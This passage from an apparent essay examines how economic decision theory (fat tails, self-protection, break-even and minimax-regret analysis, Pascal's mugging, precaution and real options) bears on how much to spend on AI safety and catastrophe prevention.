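Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, took the idea to its limit by considering fat-tailed distributions. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, the probability of extreme outcomes falls so quickly that an economist can ignore the worst of them and still get nearly the right answer. In a fat-tailed distribution, it falls much more slowly, and rare disasters can dominate the calculation.

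His model has two dates, now and about two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1, future consumption is C, and Y is the logarithm of C. People have a constant degree of risk aversion, γ, so an extra unit of consumption is worth far more to them when they are poor. The amount they would give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is

β · E[exp(−γY)],

where E means the average over everything that might happen and β discounts the future. If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known spread σ, this comes to β · exp(−γμ + γ²σ²/2), an ordinary finite number.

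But researchers have to estimate the spread from past evidence, which contains few catastrophes. Once the model accounts for this uncertainty, the bell curve becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. As Y falls towards economic collapse, its probability shrinks only as a power of Y, while the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially. The value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the average value is infinite. This holds for any finite amount of data.

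Economists call this result the "dismal theorem". It seems to confirm that ignorance is a reason to buy protection, and Weitzman argues that, other things being equal, the fuzzier the probability of an extreme event, "the less ignorable" it is. From a rough reading of 22 climate studies, he estimated about a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance that it would do so by more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly-uncertain" and thought the uncertainty strengthened his case.

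An infinite price can't guide a budget, however, because it would justify spending everything on climate change and also everything on any other danger with a similar tail. Weitzman avoids this by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be, using something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. The price is then finite, but it depends heavily on that value, which is very large and very hard to choose.

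In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepts that Weitzman made an important point about which distributions economists choose, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. In a later paper on extreme events, Nordhaus attributes the infinite loss to the combination of fat tails and unlimited exposure. Weitzman (2011) answered his critics in a symposium that also included an article by Nordhaus, writing that he was far more committed to his "simple basic ideas" than to the technical details.

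The objection about unlimited exposure is decisive for the simplest AI case. If only people alive today count, and each life is worth $10 million, then extinction is an enormous but limited loss. Jones assumes this kind of cap from the start, whereas Weitzman had to add one at the end. With the loss capped, differing estimates of the risk matter only through their average. Advocates who count all future generations raise the cap, perhaps by a huge factor, but must then persuade people who don't share that view.

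Fat tails matter more for disasters short of extinction, where a few of the worst cases could make up most of the expected harm and records of past accidents would include none of them. They matter less to a company deciding how much of its own money to spend, because if a $20 billion accident would bankrupt it, its shareholders lose no more in a $2 trillion accident. Other people bear the rest of the harm, which gives a government reason to act but gives the company's board little.

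### Why a cautious buyer may buy less protection

A more risk-averse person will generally buy more market insurance and more self-insurance. Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in a 1984 working paper, *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, that the same person won't necessarily buy more self-protection, the category that includes most alignment research.

Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, gives an example. Someone with $200 has a 65% chance of losing $100. For $30 they can cut that chance to 35%. The outcomes are:

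| | If the loss happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without protection | $100 (65% chance) | $200 (35% chance) | $135 |
| With protection | $70 (35% chance) | $170 (65% chance) | $135 |

The average and the variance, a standard measure of spread, are the same with or without protection. Protection makes the worst outcome less likely, but leaves the buyer with $70 instead of $100 if it happens. People who particularly dislike very bad outcomes will refuse the protection. Economists call them "prudent", which is confusing because they are the ones who go unprotected. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and Choice*, compare this kind of protection to a raffle ticket, because the buyer pays a definite sum for a better chance of the good outcome and may still get the bad one.

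The probability of the loss also matters. The variance of a yes-or-no loss is greatest when its probability is one half, so cutting a 10% risk to 5% makes the outcome more predictable, while cutting a 90% risk to 80% makes it less predictable. In Dionne and Eeckhoudt's example, risk aversion increases self-protection only if the probability of loss is below one half. Later work found that this threshold depends on the buyer's preferences, and that aversion to very bad outcomes can reduce self-protection even when the risk is small.

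Most estimates of extinction risk are below one half, so risk aversion could support more spending on AI safety. It adds little to the case for people with the highest estimates. For someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely, the expected number of deaths is already a strong reason to want it prevented.

Spending on AI safety comes years before the possible loss, which changes the earlier result. Peter explains that money spent today doesn't make a later loss any worse, and that under some conditions prudent people buy more self-protection when the probability of loss is below one half. If they can also save money, the earlier result returns, because they build up savings for the bad outcome instead. Savings are useless against extinction, so the earlier result applies less to that risk.

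In Jones's model, increasing the risk-aversion coefficient from 2 to 3 lowers baseline spending from 15.8% to about 14% if the value of life stays the same. A more risk-averse person feels each cut in today's consumption more sharply, and has to accept a certain cut for an uncertain benefit.

The effect of risk aversion is even harder to predict when the protection might not work. Assuming that people dislike ambiguity, which means not knowing the probabilities, doesn't help much. Peter describes one model in which this dislike increases self-protection, because the spending also reduces the uncertainty, and another in which it can reduce self-protection. In laboratory experiments, prudence tends to lower self-protection, while risk aversion raises it in some studies and has no effect in others. So the case for alignment research still depends on how much harm it is likely to prevent.

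### Is ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough?

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think expected harm is enough to justify governments spending far more than they do now. They are partly replying to other longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future. Longtermists often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent vast numbers of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that a government that accepted this argument would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in the risk, and voters wouldn't accept that.

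"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes using cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to roads and medicines, and counting only people now alive. Using estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, it puts the chance over the next century at 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The paper defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and it assumes a population of up to 9 billion. On these figures, after a small adjustment for people who die of other causes first, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

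AI accounts for a little over half of that risk, or about 0.6%. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should value removing the AI risk at nearly $60,000. A $1 trillion programme would pass the cost-benefit test if it removed a twentieth of the AI risk.

The argument uses forecasts, but they don't have to be accurate. Shulman and Thornley say it is often enough for the risks to "exceed some low value". This applies the safety director's break-even reasoning to a whole country, and it lets people who disagree about whether the risk is 5% or 50% support the same programme. People who think the risk is close to zero, or who doubt that the programme would work, still have no reason to support it. Cheap programmes pass the break-even test most easily, so the argument supports spending $10 billion on promising research much more strongly than spending 8% of GDP on whatever is available.

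It also assumes that human extinction is as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths. Chevalier questions whether people behave as if they believe that. She estimates that the United States spent about $3 billion on asteroid defense to lower the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

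Low spending on asteroid defence doesn't prove that extinction matters less. In a 2023 poll, only 9% of Americans said NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that the public may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that each country may leave others to pay. But the value placed on a life greatly changes how much risk a programme must remove to justify its cost. At $10 million a life, a $1 trillion AI safety programme has to remove 3% of a 1% extinction risk, compared with almost 40% at the value implied by asteroid defence.

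## What if nobody can put a probability on the harm?

The official who gave the pessimists one chance in ten needed a reason to choose that number over one in a hundred. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody has such a reason. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not base decisions on any existing estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. If they are right, an argument that relies on a forecast of extinction fails, and an argument for hedging has to work with very rough probabilities or none.

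### Why extinction forecasts may be worthless

A forecaster can defend a probability with past cases, a theory or her own judgment. Car insurers use records of how often similar drivers crash. Nothing like human extinction from AI has happened before, and Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from substitutes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent system. Astronomers can use theory to estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike, by observing thousands of small impacts and working out how much rarer large ones are. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do.

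Estimates then have to rest on judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and forecasting specialists known as "superforecasters" tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

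People who worry about AI accept part of this criticism. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds existing analyses of catastrophe hard to use for setting risk thresholds or comparing policies.

People can normally judge a forecaster by her record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think records are useless for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, so the second could exaggerate rare dangers for a lifetime without anyone noticing.

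A better test would need far fewer forecasts. In the example, only one question in a hundred is about an event with a probability below 1%. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and all the true probabilities were spread between 0% and 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. But even a better test wouldn't show whether someone who does well on rare bank failures and earthquakes knows anything about AI.

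Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development and favour policies that "are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". That standard is too strict for a hedge. Research on stopping AI systems from escaping human control is no help if none ever tries to escape, just as a fire extinguisher is no help in a house that can't catch fire. A reader commented under the essay that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction is itself a forecast about extinction.

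Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against policies that limit people's freedom. A government that bans the release of open AI models has to justify the ban to everyone who would have used them, and a disputed guess is a poor justification. The safety director's request for $100 million restricts nobody outside the company, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that extinction forecasts may help private decision makers such as her board.

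### Incredible certitude

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, also distrusts exact forecasts, but he thinks governments can make reasonable decisions without them. In *Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2019), he criticises researchers who report precise predictions that their evidence can't support. He thinks they do it because the scientific community rewards strong new findings and the public wants simple answers.

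Manski (2026) describes several forms of this "incredible certitude" in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*. Experts may accept a prediction mainly because everyone else does. They may choose assumptions that lead to the conclusion they want. Or they may start from rival assumptions and make confident predictions that contradict each other, which he calls "dueling certitudes". Yampolskiy's 99% chance of an AI catastrophe and LeCun's near-zero chance look like an example.

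Manski would rather have researchers make only well-supported assumptions and report the whole range of answers that remain possible. The range may be wide, but more evidence can narrow it. In one of his examples, data from three doctors put their patients' chance of survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all the patients have the same underlying chance, it must be between 50% and 60%.

Manski has applied this approach to climate change. Climate scientists often average many models into a single forecast. In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), he argues for keeping the models separate and choosing a policy that would do tolerably well whichever of them is right. He compares this to buying insurance. "The entire idea of insuring against bad future events rests on uncertainty", he says in Northwestern University's *US climate policy should be thought of more like insurance*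 (2026).

Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, but nobody knows the equivalent figure for a climate tipping point or an AI catastrophe, which weakens the comparison with insurance. Manski therefore uses minimax regret, a way to choose without probabilities.

### Choosing without a forecast

Suppose a safety programme costs $20 million and removes three quarters of whatever an AI accident would cost a company. The accident will cost either $8 million or $200 million, and nobody knows which. The company's total costs, in millions of dollars, are:

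| | Small loss | Large loss |
|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 22 | 70 |
| Without the programme | 8 | 200 |

The simplest approach is to compare the worst outcomes. The company could lose at most $70 million with the programme and $200 million without it, so by this rule it should buy the programme. Economists call the rule "maximin". Manski thinks it is too conservative because it ignores everything except the worst case.

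Minimax regret means comparing each choice with the best one in hindsight and picking the one whose largest possible regret is smallest. If a company buys the programme and the loss turns out to be small, it has spent $14 million more than it needed to. If it doesn't buy and the loss turns out to be large, it is $130 million worse off than it could have been. These are the largest possible regrets for each choice, so buying is also the better choice under this rule.

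A board that cares about average cost needs to consider the probability of the large loss, p. The programme is worth buying when

22(1 − p) + 70p < 8(1 − p) + 200p,

which is true when p is above 14/144, or about 9.7%. This is the break-even probability. The hedge argument replaces the question "How likely is the large loss?" with "Is it likelier than 9.7%?", which is often easier to answer.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends break-even analysis to regulators who know only a range. His example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) is a cybersecurity rule that would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should adopt it without asking where in that range the benefits will fall. In the AI example, it would be enough to know that the chance of the large loss is between 10% and 20%, but not that it is between 1%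 and 99%.

Minimax regret has a probability built into it, although it seems not to need one. With two choices and two possible losses, it always gives the same answer as assuming that each loss has a 50% chance. Both methods only compare $130 million with $14 million. A critic who thinks the large loss is very unlikely can reasonably reject the 50% assumption. Sunstein calls the general practice of assuming equal chances when nothing is known "essentially arbitrary".

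Under minimax regret, the best choice can also be to buy part of a programme. If half the money would buy half the protection, the company minimises its largest regret by funding about 90% of the programme. That regret is then $12.6 million, slightly less than if it bought the whole programme. Manski gives similar advice to health planners who don't know which of two treatments is better. They can give each treatment to some of the patients, which limits the damage from choosing wrongly.

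### Which worst case counts?

The case for the programme depends heavily on the $200 million. The next table changes only the large loss. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Large loss | Worst cost with / without programme | Largest regret with / without programme | Break-even chance of the large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 26.25 / 25 | 14 / 0 | None |
| 40 | 30 / 40 | 14 / 10 | 58% |
| 200 | 70 / 200 | 14 / 130 | 9.7% |
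| 2,000 | 520 / 2,000 | 14 / 1,480 | 0.9% |

If the large loss is $25 million, the company should reject the programme under any sensible rule, including minimax regret, because the programme costs more than it saves even when the large loss happens. At $40 million, the company should buy if it looks only at the worst case, but under minimax regret it should go without, or fund about 42% of the programme if it can buy part of it. At $2 billion, a board should buy even if it thinks the chance of the large loss is only 1%.

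Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, write that, in general, the best choice "can vary markedly" with the list of possibilities. They want a realistic list, because people know too little to list only one outcome but enough to rule out some imaginable ones. They acknowledge, however, that "realistic" is vague.

Deciding what is realistic still requires a judgment about probability. A board that includes a $200 million accident but leaves out a $200 billion one has decided that the second is too unlikely to matter. That is a rough forecast, even though the board hasn't had to say whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

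The list may also be too short. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that people can't conceive of every relevant event that advanced AI might cause. Omitting a catastrophe that the programme would prevent makes the programme look less valuable than it is, while omitting a harmful side effect of the programme makes it look more valuable.

Climate researchers have many models to choose from. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 model structures from published work and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. Allowing for the disagreement between models favoured faster cuts in emissions. The paper still used probabilities to average over uncertain numbers within each model, and used regret only for the differences between models. Someone planning AI safety spending could combine the methods in the same way, but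 would have fewer models to work with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that researchers usually handle uncertainty about AI catastrophe by discussing scenarios rather than modelling probabilities.

### Pascal's mugging

The break-even chance falls as the possible loss grows. A possible loss of $2 trillion would justify the $20 million programme at a chance of about one in 100,000. This seems to let an advocate win any argument by naming a bigger disaster.

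The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon. The mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but if Pascal cares only about expected value, the mugger can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor see similar reasoning in AI safety, where some people treat the loss of all future lives as almost infinitely bad, so even a tiny risk of extinction outweighs everything else.

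One reply is to limit the loss by counting only people who are alive today, as Shulman and Thornley do.

The case for some safety spending doesn't need an astronomically large loss. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this was about a thousand times too high for that label, which suggests a techno-optimist would say roughly 0.015%. If that were the chance of everyone dying, and a life is worth $10 million, removing the risk would be worth $1,500 to each American, or about $500 billion in total. A programme that removed a hundredth of the risk would be worth $5 billion, so even people who would turn down Pascal's mugger have reason to consider one.

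Giving up probabilities makes the mugging problem worse. Someone who uses expected cost can discount an absurd threat because it is unlikely. Maximin and minimax regret give full weight to every loss in the scenarios being compared, so the only protection is to leave absurd threats out. An advocate who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism and switches to one of these rules therefore has to be especially careful about which disasters to include.

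A high chance of catastrophe doesn't fully answer the objection either. If extinction is 5% likely but a grant has only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it, the funder is still relying on a very unlikely outcome. It may be easier to judge a large programme as a whole than to defend each grant separately, but someone still has to believe it could work.

### Precautions that carry their own risks

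The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against a possible harm before science has proved it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2002) distinguishes weak and strong versions. Under a weak version, governments shouldn't use a lack of certainty as an excuse for delay, and he thinks no reasonable person could object to that. A group of environmentalists set out a strong version in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

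Sunstein acknowledges that the precautionary principle can look like a plea for "regulatory insurance", but he argues that the strong version gives no guidance because every choice, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Applied to AI, it would forbid a company both from releasing a model that might help a terrorist and from withholding one that might help doctors find a cure.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) shows how this applies to a proposed treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. If countries refuse to sign and the danger is real, humanity could die out. If they sign and the danger is not real, they give up economic, medical and scientific benefits, and any country that stays outside the treaty could overtake them.

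The result of the worked example also changes if the programme itself might do harm. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which the accident would cost only $8 million but the safety research speeds up AI and causes another $150 million of damage. The company would pay $172 million with the programme and $8 million without it, a regret of $164 million. That is more than the $130 million it could regret by not buying, so the programme is now the wrong choice under minimax regret. It is still the right choice under maximin, because the worst case is $172 million with the programme and $200 million without it. Either side can therefore win a dispute over a hedge argument by adding one possibility to the list, whether a bad side effect for the critic or a bad accident for the advocate.

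In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but thinks it is attractive in some circumstances. His later paper discusses a defence by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls. Gardiner thinks it makes sense to avoid the worst case when the threat is realistic, nobody has reliable probabilities, the disaster would be unacceptable, and people care little about what they would gain by taking the risk.

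A modest research budget can meet these conditions. A company that earns billions gives up little by spending $100 million on safety, and an accident could bankrupt it. A permanent ban on advanced AI probably can't meet them, because many people care a lot about the longer lives and higher incomes that AI might bring. The hedge argument therefore justifies cheap protection much better than it justifies a ban, even when the possible catastrophe is the same.

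Critics also say that precautionary principles are redundant, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. This objection has some force here, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already recommends cheap protection against a large enough risk. But the encyclopedia also explains that people wanted such principles because governments had often ignored early warnings when timely action could have prevented serious damage. A principle can be useful for that reason even if a perfect cost-benefit analysis would give the same answer.

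### Can a budget rest on the direction of harm alone?

A government can know that a danger exists and is growing, and still not know how much to spend on it. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (Manski, 2026) examines two American climate reports from 2025 that show the problem.

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed whether greenhouse gases endanger Americans. They concluded that they do, and that the expected climate change gets more severe with every ton emitted. A hedge argument starts from this kind of claim. But the report didn't discuss the cost of preventing the damage, or measure the damage in a way that could be compared with that cost. Manski concludes that the report gives no basis for choosing between regulations.

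The other report, by five scientists chosen by the US Department of Energy, was sceptical of mainstream climate policy. It did discuss costs, and it came close to a break-even argument. It said that no emission controls are worth their cost if doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by less than 2°C, and that the case for immediate and aggressive controls is much stronger if the warming would be above 4.5°C. Manski welcomes the attention to costs and uncertainty, but he thinks the scientists worked relentlessly to make mainstream research look biased. They also argued that American vehicle emission rules would barely affect the global climate, which Manski points out could equally be a reason for countries to act together.

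A yes-or-no finding can still be useful. The Environmental Protection Agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public gave the agency the legal power to regulate them, though the finding left open how strict the rules should be. The 2023 statement on extinction from AI could similarly help persuade a government to set up a safety programme, but it couldn't help the government choose between spending $10 million and $10 billion.

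To choose how much to spend, an advocate has to say what the programme costs, how large the losses could be and how much of those losses the programme would prevent. The safety director's break-even chance of 5% depended on all three.

The amount of harm prevented is the hardest number to defend, as it was in Jones's model. If the programme in the worked example removed a quarter of the loss instead of three quarters, the large loss would have to be at least 37.5% likely for the programme to break even. If it removed a tenth, the large loss would have to be certain.

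## Does uncertainty favour spending now or waiting?

So far the board has had to choose between buying a programme today and never buying it. A real board can also wait and decide next year, after seeing what researchers learn about the danger. Sceptics of AI safety spending often say that uncertainty is a reason to wait, while supporters say it is a reason to act before it is too late. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, and their models can support either side, depending on what people would lose and learn by waiting.

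Suppose a safety programme costs $100 million. There is a 40% chance that the risk is large, in which case the programme saves $300 million. Otherwise it saves nothing. If the board pays now, its expected gain is

0.4 × 300 − 100 = $20 million.

That is better than never paying. But suppose the board will know in a year whether the risk is large, and the programme will work just as well then. It would pay only if the risk turned out to be large, so waiting is worth

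0.4 × (300 − 100) = $80 million.

Waiting is worth $60 million more because there is a 60% chance that the board will find it can keep its $100 million.

### Real options

A board that waits holds a real option, meaning it can act later, once it knows more, but does not have to. The name comes from finance, where an option can give its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder buys if the share is later worth more than that price and otherwise lets the option lapse.

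*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applies the same idea to decisions about equipment, hiring and new products. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to decide next year with better information. That loss is part of the factory's cost, so an investment with a positive expected value can still be worth delaying. The new information can be incomplete, as long as it is good enough to change some decisions.

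The effect can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found in simulations that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until an investment's benefits are twice its cost. The safety programme's expected benefits are only 1.2 times its cost.

Decamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve explain that the argument for waiting depends on three conditions: there is uncertainty, the investment is irreversible, and the investor can choose when to make it. If the board already knew that the risk was large, it would pay today. If it could get its $100 million back, it would lose nothing by paying early. If today were its only chance to buy the programme, it could not postpone the purchase.

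### What a delay costs

Protection often works less well when it starts late. If a year's delay leaves only half the benefit, the programme will save $150 million instead of $300 million, and waiting is worth

0.4 × (150 − 100) = $20 million.

That is the same as paying now, so neither option is better. If the delay destroys more of the benefit than that, the board should pay now.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the general rule: a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring a project is greater than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. In the example, the board should pay now if

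p × B × (1 − k) > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the chance that the risk is large, B is the programme's benefit in that case, C is its cost, and k is the share of the benefit left after the delay. The left side is the protection the board expects to lose by waiting, and the right side is the money it expects to save. With half the benefit left, both come to $60 million. (The rule assumes that the programme would still be worth buying after the delay. If it wouldn't be, waiting is worth nothing.)

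A rarer but larger danger can strengthen the case for waiting, even when the expected benefit is the same. Suppose the chance of a large risk is 10% instead of 40%, but the programme would then save $1.2 billion. Paying now is still worth $20 million. If delay halves the benefit, waiting is worth 0.1 × (600 − 100) = $50 million. Waiting is worth more because the board has a 90% chance of finding that it doesn't need the programme. An advocate who argues against waiting because catastrophes are rare but enormous has to show that the evidence would come too late or that delay would destroy most of the protection.

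### Paying to keep the option open

The board can also do something in between. Suppose it can spend $10 million now on preparation, such as hiring a small team and designing the programme, so that the full programme will still save $300 million if it starts next year. The board then pays the other $100 million only if the risk turns out to be large. This plan is worth

0.4 × (300 − 100) − 10 = $70 million.

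The table compares the three plans, in millions of dollars.

| Benefit left if the board waits without preparing | Pay now | Wait | Prepare, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| 90% | 20 | 68 | 70 |
| Half | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| A third or less | 20 | 0 | 70 |

Preparation is the best plan unless delay does very little damage, and it doesn't have to work perfectly. If waiting without preparing would preserve half the benefit, preparation is worth $10 million as long as it preserves at least 58% of it.

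A small team with a plan costs $10 million and may prevent no accidents by itself, so a board that considered only the preparation's direct effects would reject it. *Real Options*, on investment in telecommunications, recommends adding the value of later choices to an investment's ordinary value. Here the ordinary value is −$10 million and the later choice is worth $80 million. The same reasoning can make uncertainty a reason to invest sooner. *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) gives the example of research and development, which can lead to patents and technologies that a company may later decide to use.

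A hedge argument is therefore easier to defend for a small research team than for a large programme. But the team has to be able to expand. Ten million dollars spent on a report that nobody could turn into a working programme would not preserve the option to expand later.

### Two kinds of irreversibility

The first economists to work on this problem were mostly concerned with protecting nature. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can lower the net benefits of an activity, which is generally a reason to restrict it somewhat. In their model, a society can develop a natural area now or wait and decide later, but it can't restore the area once it has been developed.

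Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan to build a ring road through public forests around Paris. A planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible decisions too often, even if she doesn't mind risk, because the average leaves out the chance that she will later wish she had kept the forest. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment "quasi-option value".

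In both cases waiting protects the environment, but spending on protection can be irreversible too. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get its money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines how these two effects conflict. A society that expects to learn more may want to pollute less today in case the damage is permanent, or invest less in pollution control in case the equipment turns out to be useless. According to Pindyck, Kolstad's work shows that the prospect of learning favours lower pollution when control involves no sunk costs (money that can't be recovered), but could favour either choice with sunk costs.

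The theory favours delaying whichever step people can't reverse. With AI, that step could be building the technology or paying for protection against it.

Pindyck (1998; journal version 2000) quantifies the conflict in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. In his main example, an industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollutant disappears each year. Ending the emissions would cost $2 billion, none of which could be recovered. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year, a figure that is equally likely to rise or fall, by an unknown amount.

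By Pindyck's formulas, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify ending the emissions once the damage passed $16 a ton. At $20, the benefits are worth $2.5 billion, which is $500 million more than the cost. But the option to act later is worth about $780 million, so society should wait. It should act only when the damage reaches $32 a ton, when the benefits are twice the cost. If the damage were twice as volatile, society should wait until it reached almost $60 a ton.

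This result holds even if the pollutant never disappears. The formula would then put the threshold at about $21 a ton, which is lower than $32 but still above the current $20. More uncertainty always means more delay in Pindyck's models, although the effect is smaller when pollution lasts longer.

This is because a short delay does little harm in his models. Waiting a year adds only one more year's pollution, whereas acting commits society to the whole cost of the programme. That describes many environmental problems reasonably well, but it poorly describes an accident that could happen during the year of waiting and destroy everything the programme was meant to protect. A hedge argument for AI safety is much stronger against that kind of accident than against harm that builds up slowly and visibly.

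Uncertainty isn't always important, even when the risk is a sudden catastrophe. Pindyck mentions a model by Narain and Fisher in which pollution raises the chance of a disaster that permanently ruins society. Uncertainty about when the disaster will strike has little effect in this model, beyond acting like a higher discount rate. People who already know the odds, as with a dice roll, learn nothing about them by waiting. Waiting has option value when people are unsure of the odds and expect to learn them.

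*A remark on R.S. Pindyck* shows that Pindyck made a mistake in the case where damage grows with the square of the pollution, but it confirms his solution for the simpler case used above. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find that when uncertainty is small, the two kinds of irreversibility have opposing effects and there is no simple rule.

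Pindyck also acknowledges that it may be extreme to assume that all the costs are sunk. This matters for AI safety, where much of the money pays for salaries and computing time that a company could stop buying. Suppose the board's $100 million programme costs $20 million a year for five years, and the board can cancel it after the first year if the risk turns out to be small. Starting now would then waste $20 million instead of $100 million, and its expected value would be

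0.4 × (300 − 100) − 0.6 × 20 = $68 million.

Waiting is better only if a year's delay loses less than a tenth of the benefit. An advocate can answer much of the case for waiting by proposing a budget that the board can cancel. This doesn't work for a new laboratory, or for a law that forces companies to replace their equipment, because that spending can't easily be reversed.

### When learning justifies more caution today

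In the examples so far, a dollar is equally valuable whatever happens. Risk aversion makes its value depend on the outcome, which changes how people should prepare for new information.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, ask when the prospect of scientific progress justifies more precaution now. They imagine a society that consumes something that may prove toxic. People suffer the damage in the second of two periods, and its size depends on how much they have consumed over both. The paper compares two such societies with the same beliefs about the danger, only one of which expects to learn more before the second period, and asks whether that society should consume less today.

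Better information has two opposite effects on how much a society should sacrifice today. It lets people adjust their later consumption to the true danger, so they can expect to be better off on average and have less reason to make sacrifices now. But this adjustment also makes future consumption more variable, because people will consume a lot after good news and have to cut back sharply after bad news. People who are prudent in the economists' sense prepare for that variability by consuming less now.

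The second effect has to be stronger for learning to justify more precaution. In the model, this requires prudence to be more than twice as large as risk aversion:

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′).

Here v is the well-being people get from consumption, v′ is the value of an extra unit of consumption, v″ measures how quickly that value falls as people get richer, and v‴ measures how that rate of decline changes. With the standard utility functions that Jones uses, prudence is (γ + 1)/c and risk aversion is γ/c, where γ is the risk-aversion coefficient and c is consumption. Prudence is then more than twice risk aversion only when γ is below 1, which means that doubling a person's consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by less than half.

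In one of the paper's simulations, scientists start with a 50% chance on each of two levels of toxicity. A later study will move the chance of the higher level to either 70% or 30%. When γ is 0.5, the prospect of this study cuts today's consumption from 10 units to 4, or to less than 2 if people can't clean up what they have already released. When γ is 1, it makes no difference to today's consumption unless the pollution is irreversible. When γ is 2 and people can clean up, it raises today's consumption.

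Jones's baseline for AI spending has a coefficient of 2, so in this model his society would take fewer precautions because it expected to learn. Gollier and colleagues report published estimates of the coefficient from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Their condition only determines whether the prospect of better science is an extra reason to take precautions. A society that fails it may still have good reason to spend a lot on safety today.

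*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the prospect of learning can still favour keeping options open when the condition fails. The simulation with a coefficient of 2 partly supports this. When people can't clean up the pollution, a small improvement in the study sometimes makes them slightly more cautious, although a larger one can make them less cautious again.

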